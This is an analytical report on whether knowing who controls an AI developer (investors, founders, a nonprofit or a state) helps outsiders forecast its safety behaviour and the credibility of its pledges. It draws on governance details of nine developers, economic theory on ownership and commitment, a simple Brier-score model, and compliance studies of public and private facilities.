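# Does who controls an AI developer make its safety behaviour more predictable?

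## Who controls AI developers, and what it means to predict them

AI developers are the companies that train large general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Most of the leading developers have made public promises about safety, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it and, in some cases, holding it back if the tests go badly. California now requires some safety reporting, but most of the promises are voluntary. Developers also differ in who controls them. A nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, and the Chinese government can direct the country's developers without owning them. Does knowing who controls a developer help an outsider forecast what it will do about safety and judge which promises it will keep?

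Regulators, customers and rival developers all have to act on promises that they cannot enforce. A regulator must choose between relying on a pledge and writing a rule. A hospital that builds a service on someone else's model depends on that developer to keep testing it and fixing faults. A developer deciding whether to hold back a model has good reason to forecast its competitors' behaviour, because holding back gives up revenue and protects the public less than hoped if a competitor soon releases a similar model. In April 2026, for example, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public, although it was nearly as capable of cyberattacks as Mythos, which Anthropic had kept from release, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. OpenAI relied on safeguards against dangerous uses instead of withholding the model.

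### Control and profit

A chief executive makes most of a company's decisions, but the board of directors can usually dismiss the chief executive, and someone elects the board. The controlling principal is the person or body that can ultimately appoint and remove those who run a developer, or overrule them.

Elon Musk controls xAI, which makes the Grok models, through his rocket company, SpaceX. SpaceX acquired xAI on February 2, 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft of the prospectus for its stock market listing. SpaceX has Class A shares with one vote each and Class B shares with ten, and the Class B holders elect a majority of the board. Musk controls the Class B vote, and only that vote can remove him from his posts. Fortune (2026) reported that investors protested in a letter that he could therefore lose those posts only by voting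 against himself.

Control rights are the power to decide, for instance by electing directors. At Anthropic, they are almost completely separate from claims on profits. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Class T stock, which carries no claim on profits but lets its holder elect a majority of the board. The holder is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Amazon and Google own shares with the same economic rights as the public's but no votes, except where the law requires them, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, has a 26% stake in the business but appoints every director, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*. When OpenAI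 restructured in October 2025, Microsoft's stake was slightly larger than the Foundation's but did not give Microsoft this power.

Controllers fall into four broad types. A state-directed developer is one whose main decisions a government can set, whether or not it owns the shares. This category is wider than state-owned enterprises, in which a government holds a controlling stake. State direction can also be temporary, and it happens outside China. For a few weeks in 2026, the US government shaped the release decisions of two private companies whose directors it does not appoint. That summer, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" at the government's request, so that officials could assess its capabilities. The government had already directed Anthropic to restrict two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*. Anthropic announced on June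 30 that the government had lifted its restrictions on Fable 5, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, and OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9.

In an investor-driven developer, shareholders who want a return elect the board, and nobody else can outvote them. The founders of a founder-controlled developer can outvote these shareholders, usually through dual-class shares, which give some holders more votes than their stake would otherwise carry. Such shares are common in the technology industry. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

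In a nonprofit-governed developer, a nonprofit, foundation or trust appoints all or most of the directors. The people who exercise this power are mission guardians, meaning directors or trustees who can put a company's stated mission ahead of its investors' returns. Nonprofit-governed developers are often public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance investors' interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic and OpenAI's business both have this legal form. It doesn't determine who elects the directors, so a founder or a group of investors could control such a company just as a trust could.

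### Safety, predictability and credibility

How safe a developer is depends on what it does and how well its precautions work. Before the public release of GPT-5.6, for example, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found ways around the model's cyberattack safeguards "within hours". OpenAI says it dealt with them before release. Assessing OpenAI's safety would require knowing how weak the safeguards were, how thorough the repair was, and what harm the model could have done without it.

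Predictability is how accurately an informed outsider can forecast a developer's safety behaviour, whether that behaviour is good or bad. The Brier score is a standard measure of this accuracy. The forecaster gives an event a probability *p*. The outcome *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and the score is the average of (*p* − *o*)² over many forecasts. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

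A developer that ships every model on the announced date, whatever its tests show, is highly predictable and may be very unsafe. An outsider who gives each of its releases a 95% chance of being on time will score 0.0025, which is nearly perfect. A more careful developer would delay a release whenever a test went badly. If that happened about half the time, an outsider who couldn't see the test results couldn't tell which releases would be late, and would score about 0.25. Careful behaviour can therefore be harder to forecast than careless behaviour, because it depends on information that only the developer has. Publishing the test results and the rule for acting on them would remove much of the difficulty.

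The same measure gives a precise meaning to the claim that knowing who controls a developer helps predict its behaviour. Suppose two forecasters know the same things about a developer's products, finances and past conduct, but only one knows who controls it. If that forecaster does better over many decisions, the extra knowledge has predictive value. Both forecasters must know the developer's past conduct, since anyone can read that record without knowing who controls the company. The comparison would take a long time, because a developer makes only a few major release decisions a year.

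Credibility applies only to promises. A commitment is credible if outsiders have reason to expect that it will be kept when keeping it becomes a burden. xAI's status as a benefit corporation was a weak commitment because the company could drop it without outsiders noticing. xAI became a Nevada benefit corporation, a form similar to the public benefit corporation, in April 2023, and declared the purpose of making "a material positive impact on society and the environment". According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that publishes a safety index of AI developers, xAI ended that status in May 2024 without announcing it and continued to describe itself in court as a benefit corporation until May 2025.

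A developer can be predictable even if its promises are not credible. If a company breaks its promises whenever they become expensive to keep, an outsider can forecast its conduct quite well by ignoring them. A credible promise improves forecasts only about what it covers, so a developer may reliably publish its test results and still surprise outsiders with what it releases.

### Safety frameworks and public pledges

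Developers make most of their promises about dangerous models in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. The developer names a danger, such as a model that could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. It sets a capability threshold, chooses tests that should show when a model has reached it, and lists the safeguards such a model needs before release or, in some cases, before further training.

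The controlling principal rarely decides whether the safeguards are good enough. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated substitute decides whether to release, according to Stokel-Walker. The Safety and Security Committee, which sits within the nonprofit, has the authority to halt a release. The position at Anthropic is less clear. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate that such decisions go to the board. An outsider who knows who controls a developer must still work out whether the controller would hear of a dangerous release in time and whether it would step in.

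Some frameworks contain a pause commitment, which is a promise to stop developing or releasing a model if it reaches a stated danger threshold without adequate safeguards. This promise costs a developer the most to keep, because competitors can go on selling while it waits. To protect themselves, some developers have added a competitor-contingent clause, which lets them relax a commitment if rivals do not follow the same rule. OpenAI added one to its framework in April 2025. Such a clause may accurately describe what the developer would do anyway, but it means that predicting what one company will do requires predicting what the others will do.

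Governments have also collected pledges from many developers at once. In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies agreed to have people inside and outside the company test the security of new models before release, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They also agreed to protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, and to develop ways to mark AI-generated content. The commitments applied to models more powerful than those then on the market. They carried no penalties and set few measurable targets, so a company could often argue that it had complied.

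The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were more specific. Sixteen companies agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also agreed to state the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. That is a pause commitment, although each company could set its own thresholds. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu, the Chinese developer now known as Z.ai. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign. xAI signed the same month it gave up its benefit-corporation status.

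The Seoul pledge is useful for studying control because companies with very different controllers agreed to the same text and deadline. The effect of control is still hard to isolate, because the signatories also differed in size, country and how close they were to building the most capable models.

### The controllers of nine developers

The table shows who controlled nine leading developers as of December 2026. The figures for Alphabet, Meta and DeepSeek come from company filings and records from 2025.

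| Developer | Who can appoint and remove those who run it | Nearest type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven directors; the co-founders control the vote for the other three | Nonprofit-governed and founder-controlled |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints every director | Nonprofit-governed |
| Google DeepMind | Its parent, Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin have just over half of the votes | Founder-controlled, through the parent |
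| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 61% of the votes | Founder-controlled |
| xAI | Its parent, SpaceX, where Elon Musk has more than 80% of the votes | Founder-controlled, through the parent |
| Mistral | Its three founders and private investors; the split of votes is not public | Founder-controlled or investor-driven |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, its founder, with a stake of about 84% | Founder-controlled, open to state direction |
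| Z.ai | Its founders, alongside private and state-backed funds; listed in Hong Kong | Mixed, open to state direction |
| Alibaba | The Alibaba Partnership, a group of senior managers, nominates most directors; shareholders vote on them | Manager-controlled, open to state direction |

A developer's legal form alone reveals little about who controls it. In its survey of company structures, the Future of Life Institute correctly classified Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba's cloud business simply as for-profit companies. But the group includes a company where one man can outvote the other shareholders, a subsidiary of a publicly traded parent, and a business whose managers choose most of the candidates for its board.

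Musk's control of xAI is the clearest case. AFP's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026) put his share of the votes at more than 82% when SpaceX listed in June, and Tian's *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play* (2026) puts it at nearly 85%. In October 2026, the boards of SpaceX and Tesla, Musk's car maker, formed committees to explore a merger that would dilute every shareholder's holding except his, according to Dow's *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders* (2026). xAI could therefore get another new parent while Musk stays in control.

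Anthropic fits two types at once. The trust comes closest to being the controlling principal, because it elects most of the directors and a majority of the board can normally replace the chief executive. But the seven co-founders jointly own a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. Two of the founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, also run the company and sit on its board. For an outsider predicting Anthropic's behaviour, the classification matters only when the trustees and the founders disagree, and a forecaster will have seen few such cases, if any.

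The same stock exchange label can cover different degrees of control. Anthropic and SpaceX both told investors that they count as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, a category for companies in which one person or group has more than half of the votes for directors. Musk can choose SpaceX's whole board, while Anthropic's founders have a majority of the votes for only a minority of the seats.

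Google DeepMind is a mixed case for another reason. Demis Hassabis co-founded the laboratory and still leads it, but he does not control it. Alphabet, a listed company with many outside shareholders, owns it outright, and dual-class shares give Page and Brin the deciding votes at Alphabet. A forecast based on founder control would have to cover Page and Brin, who do not run the laboratory day to day, and Alphabet's executives, who must weigh its work against a very large advertising business.

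Even at OpenAI, which looks like the simplest of the nonprofit cases, the extent of the nonprofit's control is open to dispute. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, said the nonprofit has the sole power to appoint and remove the directors of the business, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed OpenAI's original plan, agrees that only the nonprofit can appoint directors but calls its right to dismiss them "non-exclusive". Many of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the board of the business, so the directors of the business largely oversee themselves.

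### Whether any leading developer is purely investor-driven

None of the nine is clearly investor-driven. Founders can outvote the other shareholders at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX, and OpenAI's investors do not choose its directors. Mistral may come closest. ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, became its largest shareholder in 2025 with a stake of about 11%, but without seeing the voting agreements, an outsider cannot tell whether the investors could overrule the founders. Alibaba's shareholders elect the board, but the partnership largely controls the list of candidates.

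Going public mostly reduced outside shareholders' power at Anthropic. Before the listing, holders of preferred shares, which early investors usually buy, elected one of the seven directors (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). Since the listing in November 2026, the founders' share has carried a majority in the vote for every seat that the trust does not fill. Anthropic warned buyers of its public shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a shareholder vote.

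Investors without votes still have influence because training a leading model costs more than any of the independent developers can pay from its own revenue. These investors can decline to provide the next round of money, or the computing power that often comes with it. Pressure from investors, together with a staff revolt, helped bring Altman back to OpenAI four days after its board dismissed him in November 2023. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI added the chief executives of two banks, Nubank and BNY, to its boards in July 2026 while it considered a stock market listing in 2027. The appointments suggest that a nonprofit controller also has to think about what investors want, though they do not show that the Foundation has changed its priorities. All four types of developer face commercial pressure, and they differ mainly in who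 has the power to resist it.

Microsoft and Amazon, which are outside the nine, are better examples of investor control. Both train their own models, and each has a single class of voting shares spread among many holders. But their shareholders elect directors to oversee cloud computing, software and retail as well as AI, so their conduct is an uncertain guide to how investors would run a company that earned nearly all its income from its models.

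## Economic theory on control and the keeping of promises

Economists have long studied why managers depart from what owners want, and why even well-meaning people break promises. Most of this work is decades old and concerns factories, prisons, tax policy and kings. It is still relevant to AI developers, because the investors, founders, nonprofits or governments that control them can all make a promise now and must decide later whether to keep it. It also gives reasons to expect these groups to behave differently from one another.

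### Executives and the people they answer to

A controller usually appoints executives and leaves most safety decisions to them. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) describes this as an agency relationship, in which a principal engages an agent to act on its behalf and gives the agent some authority to decide. The agent also has personal aims, so the arrangement has agency costs. These are what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guaranteeing good conduct (bonding), and the remaining loss from decisions that differ from those the principal would have preferred.

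Jensen and Meckling's main example is a manager who owns a whole company and then sells part of it. While he owns everything, each dollar of company money he spends for his own satisfaction costs him a dollar. If he keeps 95% of the shares, it costs him 95 cents, so he spends more. The buyers foresee this and pay less for their shares. Their examples of such spending include charitable contributions and "a larger than optimal computer to play with".

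The same arithmetic applies to safety. A founder who holds 40% of the shares and most of the votes bears 40 cents of every dollar the company spends, whether on testing or on beating a rival for prestige. His tastes will therefore shape the company more than they would if he were paying for everything, but the theory doesn't predict what those tastes are.

Caution costs mission guardians even less. The OpenAI Foundation, with its 26% stake, loses about 26 cents of each dollar the business gives up for safety, and Anthropic's trustees, who have no financial stake, lose nothing. But the trustees also lose no money if they fail to notice a dangerous release. Jensen and Meckling pointed out that agency problems also exist in universities, mutual companies and government bodies, so replacing investors with a nonprofit or a state doesn't remove the problem. A forecaster needs to know both what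 the controller wants and how closely it watches the executives.

### Situations that a promise does not cover

No safety framework can list every danger in advance. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, divided rights over an asset into specific rights, which a contract spells out, and residual rights, which cover everything else. They defined ownership as holding the residual rights. If a publisher's contract with a printer does not mention a second print run, the owner of the printing press decides whether to print one. In the same way, if a model shows a dangerous ability that the developer's framework does not mention, whoever holds the residual rights decides how to respond.

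Grossman and Hart also explained why a new owner cannot credibly promise to intervene in a company only when that would help. The owner would have to specify those occasions in advance, and residual rights are the powers that nobody could specify in advance. This is a reason to discount any assurance from a parent company, such as Alphabet or SpaceX, that its AI laboratory will make its own safety decisions.

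Control of assets also affects people who receive no orders. Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, treated ownership as the power to exclude others from an asset, distinct from a claim on its profits. In their example, a chef on a yacht could spend 100 to learn a cuisine worth 240 to one rich customer. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must later split the gain with both the skipper and the customer. He expects only 80, so he doesn't learn the cuisine. If the customer owns the yacht, the skipper is easy to replace, and the chef splits the gain with the customer alone. He then expects 120 and learns the cuisine.

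A safety researcher who spends a year learning to test one company's models is in a similar position. The skill is worth less without access to those models and the computers that run them, so the researcher has a reason to do work that whoever controls access will value. Investors without votes lack this influence over staff, even if they have a large claim on the profits. Staff can also put pressure on the controller, as they did at OpenAI in 2023.

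### Promises that stop being useful to the person who made them

A controller with good intentions may still have reason to break its word. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain where the government does not want anyone to build. People would stay away if they believed the government would never pay for dams. But they know that once the houses exist, protecting them will be the government's best choice, so they build and the government pays for the dams. This is the problem of time inconsistency, in which the best plan to announce today is not the best one to carry out later.

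Their two-period model shows where the conflict comes from. Let *S* be social welfare, π₁ and π₂ the government's policies in the two periods, and *x*₁ and *x*₂ the public's decisions. People choose *x*₁ partly according to what they expect π₂ to be. When the second period arrives, *x*₁ is in the past, and the government chooses π₂ so that

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0.

The best plan made at the start would include a further term on the left-hand side:

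(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)].

This term measures how the expected policy influences people's earlier decisions, and how much those decisions matter. A government that makes the best choice in each period ignores it. Kydland and Prescott stressed that policymakers need not be "stupid or evil" for this to happen. The problem arises even if everybody agrees on the goal. Stokey (2003) noted in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* how surprising it was that it arose in a society of identical households.

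A promise to pause has the same structure. When a developer announces one, cautious researchers may join the company and legislators may put off writing a law. By the time a model crosses the danger threshold, the developer has had most of these benefits. Keeping the promise then means losing sales, and a sincere controller may conclude that safety work funded by those sales would achieve more than the pause.

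Kydland and Prescott proposed rules that are simple, so that everyone can see a deviation, and slow to change. They suggested that new tax and monetary rules might take effect only after two years. A safety framework that a company can rewrite quickly offers neither protection. They also observed that a change of administration alters expectations at once, since people know that the new government has different priorities. A change of trustees or chief executive should alter forecasts about a developer in the same way.

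Rulers face this problem acutely because they can change the law that is supposed to bind them. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, studied England after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament gained power at the Crown's expense. An unchecked king could refuse to repay his lenders, and no court could force him to. The new institutions allowed the government to commit credibly to respecting property, and *Constitutions and Commitment* cites the capital markets as evidence of their success. As PolicyEd's *Credible Commitments* presents the argument, a rule that the sovereign can easily revise has different effects from an identical rule that it cannot revise.

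A state that directs an AI developer may be able to order a pause that no private company would accept, and can cancel the order just as easily. A founder with most of the votes has similar power within a company, although he is still subject to courts and regulators. Either could gain by accepting limits on this power. Kydland and Prescott gave the example of workers who control a government and adopt a constitution that stops them from seizing capitalists' wealth. In their example, capitalists then save more, and wages rise.

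### Giving up the right to profits

An organisation's founders can constrain themselves by making it a nonprofit. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* describes the legal scholar Henry Hansmann's theory of contract failure as the leading economic theory of why nonprofits exist. Under this theory, people prefer a nonprofit when they cannot judge the quality of what they are paying for. For example, a donor who pays for food aid abroad cannot check whether it arrived. The owner of a for-profit charity could send less food and keep the difference, whereas the managers of a nonprofit could not pay that money out to themselves as profit.

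Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) asked why an entrepreneur would ever choose the nonprofit form. Following Hansmann, they assumed that a nonprofit may not distribute profits to the people who control it. Accepting this ban works as a signal because an entrepreneur who planned to profit from poor quality would give up that reward.

The theory seems to fit AI safety, but imperfectly. A customer can tell whether a chatbot writes well but not how thoroughly the developer tested it for dangerous abilities. However, *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, a reply to Hansmann, argues that contract failure explains organisations that serve donors but confuses the analysis of those that serve customers. Leading AI developers sell to customers, and many of the people a dangerous model could harm are neither customers nor donors.

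The ban also covers less at these companies than at an ordinary charity. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) lists Anthropic and, "for now", OpenAI among nonprofit enterprises and offers a rival explanation of such enterprises based on purpose. But both businesses can pay profits to investors. The ban applies to the foundation or the trustees above them, so it weakens one motive for cutting corners there, but not among shareholders or executives who own stock. It also doesn't make trustees competent or attentive.

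### Investors who care about harm

Jensen and Meckling assumed that outside shareholders want only money. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, dropped that assumption. In their account, shareholders with some concern for society might prefer less harm even at a lower share price when a company's harm is hard to separate from its production, because they cannot simply take the profits and repair the damage with donations.

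Even then, the company may not keep to its moral aims. According to ProMarket, Hart and Zingales assumed that people care about doing right only when they feel responsible for the action. Suppose that a developer has a thousand equal shareholders, and a bidder who plans to drop its safety promises offers each of them $5 more than their shares are worth. Each would give up $1,000 to prevent the harm, but believes that one person's sale changes the chance of a takeover by only a thousandth. A shareholder who looks only at consequences therefore weighs an expected harm of $1 against a gain of $5 and sells, and the others do the same for the same reason.

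Hart and Zingales concluded that companies with such shareholders drift towards amoral conduct unless something prevents hostile takeovers. Altiorem's *Companies should maximize shareholder welfare not market value*, a summary of their work, adds that companies rarely move the other way. Shareholders who refuse on principle to take part in a harmful sale could stop the drift. Hart and Zingales also proposed that shareholders vote on company policy. Chicago Booth's *Why Companies Shouldn’t Maximize Only Profits* explains that owners who care only about profit would vote down any costly social aim, but owners with wider concerns could achieve some of their social aims. Such a vote would change little at a company where a founder can outvote everyone else.

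### Public and private provision

Would a government do better by running an AI developer itself? Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, built a model of a similar choice, with prisons as their main example. A manager can put effort *e* into cutting costs, which saves *c*(*e*) but lowers quality by *b*(*e*), and can separately put effort into improving quality. The contract is too vague to forbid either. It could equally be a set of regulations, which they treated as another kind of incomplete contract. Each unit of effort costs 1, and a prime denotes the gain or loss from a little more effort. The three cases are:

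- The best outcome for society requires *c*′(*e*) − *b*′(*e*) = 1, so that the manager counts the loss of quality.
- A private owner chooses *c*′(*e*) = 1. He keeps the savings and ignores the damage, and therefore cuts too much.
- A public manager chooses (λ/2)[*c*′(*e*) − *b*′(*e*)] = 1, where λ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how hard the manager is to replace. He needs the government's approval and so takes the damage into account, but he receives at most half of any gain and cuts too little.

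Private owners also have at least as strong a reason to improve quality as public managers, who must share the rewards and may lose their jobs before receiving them. In the model, private provision is therefore always cheaper, but its quality may be higher or lower. Hart and colleagues favoured private refuse collection, where cutting costs does little damage, and found a plausible case for public prisons, where badly trained guards can do great harm.

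Safety testing resembles the prison case, since it is hard to specify in a contract and skipping it could be very harmful. But AI safety also depends on inventing better methods, which favours private developers. Hart and colleagues found the same conflict in health care and left it to later work. Competition can discipline private suppliers when buyers can judge quality, but it does much less to protect people who never bought the product and are harmed when someone misuses it.

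Their discussion of nuclear weapons comes closer to the most severe AI risks. A government that suspects a general of treason can dismiss him immediately. If a private company held the weapons, the government would have to wait for a clear breach of contract, which might come too late. Public control therefore has an advantage even if the general is no more trustworthy than the company's owner, because the government can intervene earlier.

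The basic model assumes that officials want what is best for society. When Hart and colleagues relaxed this assumption, they found that corrupt politicians privatise too much and that politicians who reward supporters with jobs privatise too little. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* challenges another assumption, that public managers are simply easier to replace. It argues that their incentives are weak because they lack control rights, which it links to the government's greater willingness to cover losses. If so, a state-run developer could be slow to improve its safety methods even if its managers had secure jobs.

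### What to expect from each type of controller

The table applies each theory to the four types of controller. The predictions assume the controller can make the developer do what it wants, and the original works are mostly about other kinds of organisation.

| Theory | Safety | Predictability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agency costs | Investors pay for precautions that protect profits. Founders follow their own tastes. Nonprofits and states lose little by being cautious but may supervise loosely. | High for investors, whose aim is known; low for founders until their tastes are known; in between for nonprofits and states |
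| Residual control | In new situations, investors favour returns, founders their own views, nonprofits the mission and states current policy. | Highest for investors, because the other three aims leave more room for interpretation |
| Time inconsistency | All four are tempted to drop a pause once they have had the benefits of promising it. | High for all when the temptation is obvious; a change of leadership unsettles forecasts most for nonprofits and states |
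| Ban on distributing profits | Nonprofits have less reason to cut hidden safety work. States have no private owner to enrich. Investors and founders keep the savings. | Better for nonprofits on hidden quality; little help with release decisions for any type |
| Public and private provision | Investors and founders cut hidden safety work too far but innovate more. A public-spirited state does the reverse. Nonprofits probably fall in between. | High for private cost-cutting; for states, it depends on whom officials serve; unclear for nonprofits |
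| Power to revise the rules | States, and to a lesser extent founders, can release themselves from promises. Nonprofits and investors can too, if they may amend the rules alone. | Low for any unchecked controller whose priorities may change |
| Drift through takeovers | Investor-driven developers drift towards profit. Founders, nonprofits and states can block a bid. | The direction is clear for investors; for the others, it depends on what the controller wants |

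Most of these theories imply that investors are the least safe controllers but the easiest to predict. They disagree most about the value of a controller whom nobody can remove. For Hart and Zingales, such a controller protects a company's moral aims from a buyer who would abandon them. North and Weingast's argument implies that such a controller's promises are less credible, because nobody can punish the controller for breaking them. Both can be right, because a secure controller can keep pursuing whatever aims they have. An outsider still has to find out what those aims are and how likely they are to change.

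### A model of one pledge

A simple model combines these considerations. A developer has promised to hold back a dangerous model, and keeps the pledge if

*wH* + *P* > *C*.

*H* is the harm that keeping the pledge would avoid, and *w* is the weight the controller gives that harm relative to its own costs. *P* is the penalty for breaking the pledge, such as a fine or the loss of customers, and *C* is the cost of keeping the pledge. The numbers that follow are illustrative and were not measured at any company.

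Let *H* be 10, *C* be 6 and *P* be 0. The controller then keeps the pledge only if *w* is above 0.6. Investors have a weight of 0.1, so they compare 1 with 6 and always break the pledge. A founder's weight is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.2, and an outsider cannot tell which. A nonprofit's weight is 0.8, but there is a 25% chance that a new board with a weight of 0.1 will replace the present one before the decision. A state's weight is 0.7, but there is a 30% chance that its priorities will change and lower the weight to 0.2.

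The forecaster in the table knows these chances and bets on the more likely outcome. The last column gives the average Brier score if the forecaster states the correct probability instead.

| Controller | Chance of keeping the pledge | Forecaster's error rate | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investors | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Founder | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Nonprofit | 75% | 25% | 0.19 |
| State | 70% | 30% | 0.21 |

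If holding the model back prevents harm, investors are the least safe of the four controllers and the most predictable. The nonprofit is the safest, but a forecaster will be wrong about it a quarter of the time. The founder keeps the pledge more often than investors do but is the hardest to forecast.

In the model, knowing who controls a developer also makes forecasts more accurate. If the four types of controller are equally common, a forecaster who does not know which one controls a developer should expect it to keep the pledge about 49% of the time. This forecaster would predict a broken pledge and be wrong about 49% of the time. A forecaster who knows the controller is wrong about 26% of the time on average, and the average Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.16.

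That advantage disappears when the penalty or the cost is large enough. If *P* is 6 and *C* stays at 6, even investors compare 7 with 6, so everyone keeps the pledge. If *P* returns to 0 and *C* rises to 12, even the most concerned founder compares 9 with 12, so everyone breaks it. In both cases, a forecaster who doesn't know who the controller is makes no mistakes. With these weights, the controller's identity matters only when *C* − *P* is at least 1 and less than 9.

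A law with a heavy and certain fine can therefore make a developer's behaviour more predictable than a change of controller would. Fierce commercial pressure can make it equally predictable that developers will break their promises. The theories about ownership matter most for promises between these extremes, where keeping a promise is costly but affordable and the penalty for breaking it is mild.

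### Hidden priorities and rival developers

Outsiders cannot observe *w*. A founder's speeches about safety are poor evidence, because a founder who cares little about harm can give the same speeches. Costly choices are more informative. In the model, a founder who has kept one pledge at a cost of 6 must have a weight of 0.9. If that weight is stable, the forecaster can correctly predict that the founder will keep the next pledge on the same terms. A nonprofit's record is less reassuring, because even if its present board has kept every promise, there could still be a 25% chance that a different board will be in charge next time.

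Founder-controlled developers could therefore go from the least predictable to among the most predictable as their records grow. But most of that improvement would come from the record, not from knowing the share structure. Knowing who controls a developer helps with prediction when it shows whether the same person will make the next decision. Past conduct is a good guide if a founder with secure control remains in charge, but not if half the trustees are about to leave.

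Small errors in the numbers can also change the ranking of the founder, the nonprofit and the state. If *C* is 7.5 instead of 6, the state breaks the pledge whatever its priorities, and the forecaster's error rate for it falls from 30% to 0%. If *C* is 1.5, the founder and the state always keep the pledge, while the nonprofit still breaks it a quarter of the time. Only the error rate for the investors stays at 0% for every value of *C*, because their weight is fixed and known.

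The cost in turn depends on what rival developers do. A competitor's release of a similar model raises *C* and may lower *H*. For example, two developers have controllers with a known weight of 0.6, *H* is 10 and there is no penalty. Keeping the pledge costs each developer 4 if the other also keeps it and 8 if the other breaks it. Since 0.6 × 10 is 6, each will keep its pledge if it expects the other to do so, and will break it if it expects the other to break theirs. A forecaster who knew both controllers' weights would still need to know what each developer expected of the other.

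## Studies of safety in state-owned enterprises

In theory, a state that owns a hazardous business will take fewer hidden shortcuts on safety than a private owner would, as long as its officials want what is best for the public. Theory can't show how often they do. Some evidence comes from waterworks, power plants, hospitals and mines, which governments and private companies have run for decades under the same safety laws while regulators counted violations and deaths. The counts give little sign that state owners are safer, and they suggest that knowing whether a state owns a facility only slightly improves a forecast of its conduct.

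### Public and private facilities under the same laws

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) compares how well US public agencies and private companies complied with two federal laws. The Clean Air Act limits air pollution. The Safe Drinking Water Act sets standards for tap water and requires utilities to test it and publish the results. The air pollution data cover 3,102 power plants (11% government-owned) and 1,009 hospitals (18% government-owned) from 2000 to 2011. The drinking water data cover 4,277 utilities (89% government-owned) that each served at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013.

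They chose these industries because public and private hospitals do much the same work, which is less true of a city incinerator and a private aluminium smelter. Their statistical models adjusted for state, year, and differences such as size, past violations and local poverty. The table shows the remaining difference between public and private facilities.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
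| --- | --- | --- |
| Any air pollution violation during the year | About 1 percentage point more likely (9% of the average rate) | Yes |
| Serious air pollution violation during the year | About 1 percentage point more likely (20% of the average rate) | Yes |
| Health violations at water utilities | 0.02 more per year (14% of the average) | Yes |
| Testing and reporting violations at water utilities | 0.18 more per year (29% of the average) | Yes |
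| Any sanction after an air pollution violation | About 1% less likely | No |
| Financial penalty after an air pollution violation | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a water violation | About 3% less likely | No |

Public facilities broke the rules more often on all four measures. The widest gap in the water data was in testing and reporting, where a violation usually means that staff took too few samples or announced a problem late. Konisky and Teodoro considered these violations a better test of management than health violations, which can result from river pollution outside managers' control. The reporting gap is also more worrying for outsiders, who depend on those reports to know whether the water is safe.

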